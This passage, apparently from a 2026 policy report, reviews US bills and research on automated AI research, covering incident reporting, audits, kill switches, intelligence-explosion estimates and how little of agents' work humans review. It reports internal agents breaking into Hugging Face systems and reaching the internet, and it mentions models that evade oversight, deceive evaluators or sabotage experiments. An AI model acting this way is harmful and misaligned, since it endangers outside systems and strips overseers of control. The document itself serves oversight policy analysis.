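The word "unprompted" could make the provision much weaker than it looks. Work at AL4 starts from a human request, so the bill, read literally, would cover only something close to AL5. Anthropic placed none of its research at that level in September. A company whose model led a quarter of its research might therefore have had nothing to report. Commerce could read the word more broadly. For example, if someone asks an agent to repair a failed training run and it goes on to redesign the training method, the redesign is arguably unprompted. The bill also lets the Secretary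 add other capabilities by regulation.

The list covers models that evade oversight, deceive their evaluators or break into other systems, even if nobody is hurt. It would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than California's law did. The bill exempts behaviour that a company deliberately elicits in a test, unless it indicates how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills but did not ask them to attack a real company. It concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due by 27 July.

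Companies would also have to report some near misses. For example, if an agent left a model's weights on an unprotected server and an honest stranger found them before a thief did, the company would have to report it because the stranger, not its own safeguards, prevented the theft.

Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. Congress could therefore learn of a danger nine days after the company did. The bill directs Commerce to set a shorter deadline for companies to report imminent dangers, but doesn't specify what it should be.

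Companies would get considerable protection in return for candour. The public couldn't obtain the reports, courts couldn't admit them as evidence against the company, and governments couldn't use them to regulate it. This responds to former officials' worry, raised at the CSET workshop, that a legal duty would make companies more guarded. A broad exception would still let agencies use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could also demand records, summon witnesses and fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

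The closest match in the research to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is a 2025 workshop paper by Clymer and colleagues, which proposed that developers rapidly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks from automated research. There is little evidence that the paper influenced the bill. Moran's office justified the bill partly by pointing to AI systems "accelerating their own development" (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*), and Moran described it to Reuters as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Both descriptions fit the paper's proposal, but someone who had never read the paper could have written a bill that fits them too.

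### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party. It came out of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft ran to 269 pages, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. The draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development was one source of controversy, and the idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism, Mollenkamp reported.

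Much of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn the state laws into federal ones. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that covers decisions about internal use, and send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from that use every three months. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California leaves their quality to the companies.

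To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. This test covers many more research-heavy companies than California's revenue test, but it would still exclude a company that sold nothing.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This limit fits automated research poorly, because such research is likely to make training more efficient. If agents found a way to match a covered model's capabilities with a tenth of the computing power, the new model could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

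The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the earlier draft allowed 15 days and that three of the four kinds of incident don't require any harm. One of these is loss of control, which counts in California only if it causes death or injury. Under the 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

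Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, called the break-in the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would disclose such incidents only to officials. Incident reports would go to Commerce in confidence, and to any state attorneys general who asked for them. Congress and the president would receive anonymised totals once a year, from 2028.

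#### Audits and verifiers

Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, emphasises the difference between the two checks. A company could pass the audit by following a weak framework, but the verifier could still object to the framework.

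The verifiers are the bill's best chance of exposing automated research. Their work explicitly covers internal use. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and they would report to the government at least every six months. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show how its methods would keep up with "technological and organizational changes" in how companies develop models. Agents taking over researchers' jobs is such a change, so a verifier would have good grounds to ask how much of the work agents do and who checks it.

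But the bill would not require companies to measure this unprompted, because it has no separate category for automated research. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so a company could again leave a sharp acceleration in its research out of the quarterly summary.

The verifiers' standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A company could argue that its automated researcher might help cure cancer, and that this justifies a considerable risk. The verifier would then have to weigh the benefit against the risk, although both are speculative. The rules for verifiers would take up to 180 days to write, and companies would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce issued the first suitable licence. Even if the bill had become law at the end of 2026,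 the verifiers might not have started until mid-2028.

#### The power to suspend internal use

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could challenge an order before the department and in court, and would face fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying one.

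An order could apply only to particular uses, so Commerce could forbid a company to use a model for AI research while letting it continue to serve customers. The Institute for Progress later suggested something close to this for pacing, but it wanted to consider thresholds for the speed of progress, while the bill requires a present or impending catastrophe. Commerce could stop research agents that were attacking hospital computers, but it probably couldn't stop agents that were making models twice as capable every month if there were no sign of an imminent disaster.

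The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but if those rules proved too weak for automated research, New York's new office could no longer add its own requirements.

The best evidence of where the FRONTIER Act's measures came from is their resemblance to the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the earlier draft's main duties largely mirrored those laws. California's law drew explicitly on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and the Act's independent checks bring back a recommendation from that report that California had mostly dropped. Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving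 the bill, but didn't name any. The employees' letter appeared five days after the bill, so it can't have been a source.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the bill most directly concerned with automated research. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it. The four-page bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves.

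It would also change the voluntary agreements under which the government tests models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Under the bill, NIST could sign a new testing agreement only if it met two conditions:

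- The company agrees to disclose, on request, how far AI systems helped to build the model. It might hand over figures that it already keeps, or estimate how much of the AI systems' work no person reviewed and explain its method.
- The evaluation tests whether the model can do AI research autonomously.

Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's ratio of agent effort to human labour are the kind of figures NIST could request. The estimate of unreviewed work would be more revealing. If two companies both reported that AI led 30 percent of their research, but people checked nearly all of that work at one company and only a tenth of it at the other, the second would have far less control. A company that keeps no such figures would still have to make an estimate. Companies' estimates wouldn't be comparable at first, but NIST could use the descriptions of their methods to work towards a common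 method.

Technically, the bill binds the government and not the companies. Rep. Pat Harrigan's office emphasised in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that it creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary. A company that didn't want to disclose its figures could decline to sign an agreement with NIST. The bill would then also forbid NIST to sign a narrower agreement to test that company's model for hacking or biological risks. Companies gain from government testing, so they might accept the new terms, but the company with the most to hide about its research would have the strongest reason to refuse.

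The bill also applies only to evaluations before deployment. NIST could ask a company that wanted to release a model how much the company's internal agents had helped to build it. If the company never released its best research model, NIST might never test that model. Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing before release, has the same gap.

The required test of research ability would be hard to design. CSET found no benchmarks for the upper levels of research, so CAISI would have to build its own or rely on expert judges, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

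This bill has the clearest recorded link to the documents in this debate. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". But that letter asked for international work on tools for slowing automated research, while the bill would only measure such research in the United States. The bill is much closer to the indicators that CSET, GovAI and the Institute for Progress had proposed, none of which the announcement mentions. The bill's published file is also timestamped 9 July, almost three weeks before the letter. If drafting began then, the sponsors already had the idea for the bill, and the letter gave them an occasion to introduce it.

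### Shutdown powers, coordination and whistleblowers

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm.

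An off switch would be much less useful against a model that had copied itself to machines elsewhere, which is the case that worried Fist and colleagues. The bill also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only federal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress wanted both, it would have to decide which department was in charge.

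Another bipartisan bill would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first, according to a July announcement (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). This could make it easier for companies to slow down together, since rivals that agree to hold back a product may fear breaking competition law. However, the announcement refers to deployment, and companies could all delay a model's release while still using it to build the next one, which would widen the gap between internal and public models.

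The FRONTIER Act's nine sections don't include whistleblower protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could provide it. Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the public. It is broader than California's act, which excludes contractors and covers mainly safety staff. The bill predates the California Report, so the report couldn't have influenced it, but both support letting people report dangerous conduct even when it is legal.

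### Proposed bans

On 28 September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The plan would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and release of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it.

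Khanna's proposal is the closest any American proposal has come to the 2024 Beijing red line, which forbids AI systems to improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. Under his proposal, a public agency would give the approval, rather than a hurried engineer at the company. He would still need to define self-improvement, and the definition could affect who faces criminal penalties for deploying an unauthorised system.

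Khanna said he had based the plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Palisade Research. His statement is direct evidence that researchers influenced a proposal, although it doesn't link any clause to a specific report.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a broader plan on 3 September. It would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the plan's definition of that term includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. Under the plan's definition, a model that only matched a good human researcher at all cognitive tasks might be illegal. The ban would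 therefore limit full automation of AI research indirectly, by forbidding systems that could carry it out.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, is a less drastic response to the same fear. It would have the Department of Energy assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a recommendation for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for keeping even nationalisation as an option.

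### Measures, matching reports and status

| Measure | Bill | Closest match in the research | Evidence of a link | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report within seven days that a model can automate AI research | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Clymer and colleagues | Similar subject only | Referred to House Energy and Commerce in June; no action in July record |
| Frameworks and quarterly summaries covering internal use | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Stix and colleagues; Bommasani and colleagues | Earlier draft mirrored state laws, and California's cites Bommasani and colleagues | Pending in House Energy and Commerce, September |
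| Annual audits and licensed verifiers | FRONTIER Act | Bommasani and colleagues | Co-sponsor credits unnamed researchers | As above |
| Figures on AI's share of research; tests of research ability | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | CSET; Chan and colleagues; Fist and colleagues | Sponsor cites the employees' letter | Introduced, September record |
| Ability to shut models down; emergency orders | AI Kill Switch Act | Disaster planning in Stix and colleagues | Similar subject only | Introduced, July |
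| Protection for staff and contractors | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bommasani and colleagues; CSET | Bill came before both reports | Introduced, May 2025 |
| Temporary ban on self-improving models | Human Control Over AI Act | Beijing red line | Sponsor consulted METR, MIRI and Palisade | Announced, September |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar plan | None closely | None known | Announced, September |

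### The case against mandates

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed mandatory rules. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and argued in September that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. On 29 September he told reporters that executives would be careful because their companies were at stake, and that they would police each other, Common Dreams reported. Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation and was less qualified than the people building the technology, and he hoped that any safeguards would be voluntary.

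Johnson's point about expertise has some merit. A legislature that tried to specify how a company should supervise its research agents would probably get it wrong, and even researchers who study automation disagree about how to measure it. But Congress can require companies to report information without resolving either question, and it has more reason to do so if officials know less than the companies do.

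Trump's argument about incentives is strongest when a company's mistakes hurt its customers, because they can leave. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI internal agents that broke into its systems. The FRONTIER Act's audits are unlikely to bankrupt companies, because they would apply only to those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI, for which an audit is a small expense. An emergency order suspending an important model could be extremely costly, so the stronger objection is to the power to issue such orders and how a government might use it.

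CAISI's record is the best practical case for voluntary cooperation. Companies frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can really do. A company required by law to cooperate might hand over only what the law specified. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the results become embarrassing.

Some advocates of regulation had their own objection to federal action. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused the White House and the industry of lobbying for a law that would replace state rules with voluntary commitments. If he was right about their aim, such a law could leave officials with less information than they have now, because it would end California's quarterly summaries without requiring anything in their place.

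Republican leaders were divided. According to WLRN, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz to revise a 2023 AI safety bill. Politico had reported that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

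This closely resembles the internal layers that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, and it has the same weakness. An auditor could examine how a company's research agents work, and a board committee could ask why people review so little of the agents' output. But if the company left internal research out of the audit, no official could use the accord to make the company include it. The government also wouldn't necessarily learn what the auditor had found.

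The accord might gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. After another break-in by internal agents, the victim's lawyers might argue that a careful company would have had the controls the accord describes. That would help the victim seek compensation, but it wouldn't give the government an early warning.

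### How CAISI became CAISSI

The government's AI testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agency's own NIST page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

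NIST gives no date for the latest name change, but it almost certainly followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on 12 October, so the change probably happened in the two weeks between the order and that article.

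The order doesn't alter any statute, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. But the order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. The FRONTIER Act relies on the existing definition of AI, so a new one could change which models the act covers. The new term also makes the debate harder to follow, because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence while the executive branch uses nearly the same word for every AI system.

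The centre's published mandate concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and doesn't mention automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would add that subject at an unsettled time for the centre. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that the director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In October, CNA relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Fist and colleagues had wanted the centre to be independent as well as have direct access to the White House, and moving its leaders closer to the president could make independence harder.

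Congress was considering separate proposals to give the centre a permanent legal basis. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. The American Leadership in AI Act, from Lieu and Obernolte, would provide $10 million. The Institute for Progress had asked for at least $84 million a year.

### Prospects at the end of 2026

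The latest records show no vote on any of the three main bills. In July, Moran's bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had no co-sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the same committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed that bill only as introduced.

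The House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the November elections. Congress could still pass a bill in the remaining weeks, but any bill it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and a member must reintroduce it. Speaker Johnson's views matter a lot until then because he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act best fits his preference for voluntary measures. It would also give the government the most specific information about automated research, if the companies agreed to supply it.

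## Autumn 2026: proposals for mandatory reporting, outside access and congressional action

While the House bills were still in committee, researchers and California officials argued that governments shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer information about automated research. In September, 22 researchers, some from the leading AI companies, asked policymakers to consider compulsory reporting and outside inspectors. In November, Apollo Research listed what companies should report, a California agency recommended new state powers, and the Center for American Progress called for a special committee of Congress.

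### The feedback loop

Alan Chan, who had led GovAI's March paper on metrics, wrote the September paper with a mostly different group that included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion through better software, without more or better chips.

They describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to a company's workforce. The larger workforce builds better systems, which do research faster or more cheaply and so enlarge the workforce again.

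The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a human researcher. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output equals the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, Chan and colleagues put the number between 2 million and 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to use all that capacity for research.

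The workforce could then grow on the same chips, because companies keep finding ways to run a model of a given quality with less computing power. At the current pace of improvement, Chan and colleagues expect the workforce to grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that could slow the loop. Diminishing returns has the most evidence. The easy ideas run out, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Drug development, agriculture and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate.

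Research also needs chips and data. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. It's unclear whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but others may not hold in a huge model. The supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, however, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Agents can also test many AI research ideas on a computer, while progress in biology may still depend on slow experiments.

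Some tasks may be hard to automate, and by Amdahl's law they would limit how much automation speeds up research overall. One theoretical study found that research on hardware and software together could still produce an explosion if automation advanced fast enough. Nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest.

Other work, such as a long training run, takes time that a larger workforce doesn't directly reduce. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train a new one with less computing power, but it isn't clear how much either method can achieve.

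### Returns to research effort

The numerical argument for an explosion depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which compares how much extra research labour speeds up progress with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, progress fades when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and accelerates when r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

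dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means extra labour helps more, while a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and r is λ divided by β.

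The values come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by about 31 percent, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

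The table compares this result with two invented cases. The case where r is 0.8 assumes λ = 0.8 and β = 1.

| Time needed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.4 (average estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.8 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 13.6 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine | 75 months | 41 months | 17 months |

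The tenfold figure holds only if AI is already doing all the research and there is no shortage of chips or data. λ and β must also stay constant while software becomes several hundred times better. The effective number of researchers must rise in proportion to software quality, which is reasonable when better software means that each copy needs less compute to run, but more doubtful when it means that each copy is smarter.

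The λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers duplicate work. They suggest that gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power, because companies were rapidly adding chips during the years the data cover. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. A government therefore can't tell from an r above 1 alone how much warning it would get.

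It is also uncertain whether r is above 1. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion.

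Some of the errors could be in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training. Better software might also produce a few brilliant AI researchers who achieve what millions of mediocre ones couldn't.

### Signs of weak acceleration

So far, AI doesn't seem to have made research productive enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Chan and colleagues accept this but think newer systems are getting close. They rely on a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which recent productivity gains fell short of that threshold. Epoch AI's capabilities index also showed no recent acceleration as of August.

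In the July note on that work, METR's two co-authors list ways an acceleration could start and then fade. Companies could run short of data, or of chips to train models, run them or do experiments, or AI's gains could stay confined to algorithms or to AI research. The co-authors didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which the case for an explosion depends on.

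In a later assessment, METR found more acceleration. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. This increase is large but far less than tenfold, and it concerns one company and the kind of task on which AI improves most easily.

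The underlying research is thin. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of r, METR's note, and a study of whether a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion. Much of the evidence for an explosion and some of the best reasons to doubt one therefore come from the same few people, who have largely lacked access to the companies' internal figures.

### What companies would report

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. For the first, they say governments should consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors, and should also consider paying for independent measurement.

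| What officials need to know | What companies could report |
|---|---|
| How likely an explosion is | How far chips, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes limit progress; how research spending divides among people, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Whether one has begun | How much of the research AI produces; how fast AI is progressing, for example through more efficient algorithms |
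| Whether people are still in control | How the company decides to widen its use of AI researchers; where it uses them in high-stakes decisions; how it oversees them; incidents involving internal systems |

The spending figures would allow better estimates of r. For example, if research progressed faster when a company spent more on running AI researchers but no more on experiments, a shortage of chips for experiments would look like less of an obstacle.

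This goes further than the Institute for Progress's earlier proposal that companies publish such metrics voluntarily. "Consider" is still a cautious word, which 22 people with different employers could accept more easily than a draft law. Pachocki's and Clark's names on the paper don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to supporting a mandate.

Chan and colleagues would reserve the strongest duties for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of it. A company with no sales could be covered, whereas California's revenue test would exempt it from most duties on internal use. Officials would need a good test of research ability to decide who is covered, and benchmarks for the upper levels of research have been the hardest to build.

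### Evaluators inside the companies

Reports are reliable only if companies fill them in honestly, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally. The evaluators could be accredited private auditors or public bodies. Another option is to place evaluators inside certain companies to audit or supervise research as it happens. Testing before internal use could reveal that a model tends to sabotage experiments, and an on-site evaluator could also notice that staff had stopped checking the experiments.

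The paper's precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Both agencies can punish the companies their inspectors oversee.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards voluntary outside evaluation that month. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues see interest in the same idea in the White House accord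 and in an order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 18 September.

The value of such a pledge depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish unwelcome findings. The public version of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, lacked most of the decisive evidence. Evaluators also have a reason to avoid upsetting a company, since it may not invite them back. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

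Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the government to require embedded independent reviewers without waiting for Congress to settle the larger questions. A requirement would stop a company from dismissing the reviewers, though it would still need to specify which records they could demand.

### Steering, constraining and adapting

Under their second priority, Chan and colleagues list four ways to slow or limit automated research:

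- Set conditions that a company must meet to continue, such as good monitoring of its research agents, wider consultation, or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period.
- Prepare tools to check whether companies or countries are keeping an agreement to pace AI progress.
- Oversee data centres that run automated research more closely, and agree with their operators on how to respond to incidents, including how to pause particular research jobs.
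- Require companies to carry out some tests and uses of AI researchers in isolation, for example on networks with no outside connection.

A limit on capability gains is the closest of these to a speed limit. To enforce it, officials would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game. Isolation is easier to inspect, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for it because OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet.

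Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could delay useful progress, and that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favourite. They don't say how to prevent this. Publishing the reasons for each restriction and letting companies challenge it in court would help, but by the time a court ruled, the restriction might no longer matter.

Governments could also steer research towards safety or neglected diseases through tax incentives, computing power, prizes and promises to buy a product once it exists. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents and warning signs, negotiate agreements and fund research on verifying them. They could also rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and state whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding its automated research. This last measure seems the riskiest, because a threat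 could instead lead the rival to speed up.

The third priority is to prepare for effects that would arrive faster than governments normally act. Officials could respond more quickly by using AI safely in their own work, and they could write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises or loss of control. Chan and colleagues also want protection against officials who might misuse AI. A government could publish the rules its AI systems follow and require those systems to obey the law. Citizens would need timely access to AI tools that help them detect and contest abuses. To guard against people who use AI to cause harm, society would also need better defences, such as medical countermeasures against engineered diseases.

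### Handing off work, review and decisions

Chan and colleagues described only in broad terms what governments should be able to find out. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed specific measures in November. Apollo's 2025 primer was about where companies use their best models, while the new paper is about which parts of the research process people still control.

They divide handoff into the delegation of work, review and decisions. They think companies have nearly finished delegating the work. Besides writing code, agents generate and filter training data and grade models' performance during training. Companies are also delegating review, with AI monitors checking the work first and people reading only a small selection.

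Decision-making has shifted to AI less than other parts of research and development. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between setting the direction, which means choosing the questions and experiments, and authorisation, which means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-undo consequences if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They cite company forecasts that the handoff to AI will be complete in 2027 or 2028.

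They estimate that the about 50 transcripts people at Anthropic read each week make up at most 0.0001 percent of agent activity.

Elsewhere in the paper, Pistillo and colleagues give a much looser upper limit of 0.01 percent, which also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's own reporting implies that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of coding transcripts were sent for review. The Anthropic figure covers only the company's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review, so the 50 don't include engineers who check an agent's code before accepting it.

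### A reporting standard for handoff

Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, the government's AI testing body, to set up a task force that would quickly write a first reporting standard. Companies could report confidentially to officials, include the information in the safety documents that state laws require, or both. Independent examiners or officials would check the reports. The paper proposes seven measures.

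| What companies have handed off | Measure | What a company would report |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Detection of flaws | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitors and people |
| Review | Time to review and fix | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Direction-setting | Automation levels | Level for each type of task, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task |
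| Direction-setting | Resources | Chips that agents can use for experiments as they choose; access to training runs and tests |
| Authorisation | Reserved decisions | List of decisions that only people may make |
| Authorisation | Human judgement | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people reject |
| Authorisation | Breaches | Description of every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

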